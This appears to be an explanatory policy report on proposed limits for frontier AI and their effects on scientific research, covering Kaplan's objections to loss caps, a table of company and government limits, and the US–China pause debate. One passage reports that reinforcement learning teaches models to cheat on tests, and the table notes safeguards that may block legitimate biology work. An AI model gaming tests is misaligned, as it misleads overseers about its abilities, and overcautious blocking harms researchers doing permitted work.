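Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects to using loss as a limit. He argues that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which comes after the stage that loss measures.

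The last objection is serious, because reinforcement learning also teaches models to cheat on tests. It has contributed a great deal to AI's progress in mathematics too, so a limit on loss alone might not restrict the models that make discoveries. Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal also doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

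### Which limits apply to science?

In June 2026 Goodrich wrote that nobody knew whether or how governments would regulate the use of AI for scientific discovery. The limits since then have mostly not been about science:

| Limit | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on scientific research |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for biology and chemistry | Company policy | Safeguards may block some legitimate work; approved users can get more access |
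| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Company policy | Delays the use of new models in AI research |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with dates from 31 December | None directly; the published deadlines don't mention research |
| US–China talks | A safety channel and spoken assurances | None announced |
| OpenAI's limit on capability | Proposal | Would limit how strong scientists' models could become |

The reported pause in research on breaking encryption would be the clearest limit on a particular subject, but the National Security Agency disputes that it is slowing AI. Britain may add rules for AI-designed medicines. Its AI Biosecurity Lab will help the medicines regulator to "inform the regulation" of them, according to the Cabinet Office.

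### Cooperation that continues

Researchers in the three countries still work together. Two examples from January 2026 are the study of 41 million papers, by a team in Chicago and Beijing, and ARIA's project on ageing cells, which brings together University College London and Edison Scientific.

Shared software connects more people than joint projects do, since researchers in all three countries use Lean and anyone can download ScienceOne 2.0.

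None of these examples is a joint programme of all three governments. Scientists can keep publishing together and sharing code without a treaty, whereas official agreements are easier to interrupt, as the pause in the US–British technology deal showed.

### Would restraint hand the lead to a rival?

Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also thinks careful companies and good laws can make AI much safer without a halt (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

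Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed, American companies would resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

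The two men disagree mostly about how long safety research will take. If Chinese models really are about 90 days behind, a six-week delay by every American company would use up about half of the lead. The United States could stay ahead after that delay even if China didn't slow down, but not after a delay of several years. For a long slowdown, each side would also need a way to check that the other was keeping its word, and nobody has agreed on one.

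Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he says Amodei hasn't shown how a small lead in AI models would become military domination, when factories, energy and alliances matter too.

Slower AI development would delay some discoveries, but the harm would depend on the field. Mathematicians would notice the delay quickly, while a patient waiting for a medicine that needs a 52-week trial would lose much less from a six-week delay in training a model.

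The three countries may find it easiest to agree on limits in biology. This is because an engineered virus could spread to all of them no matter who made it, and a common rule for handling dangerous requests would reveal little about who has the best model.
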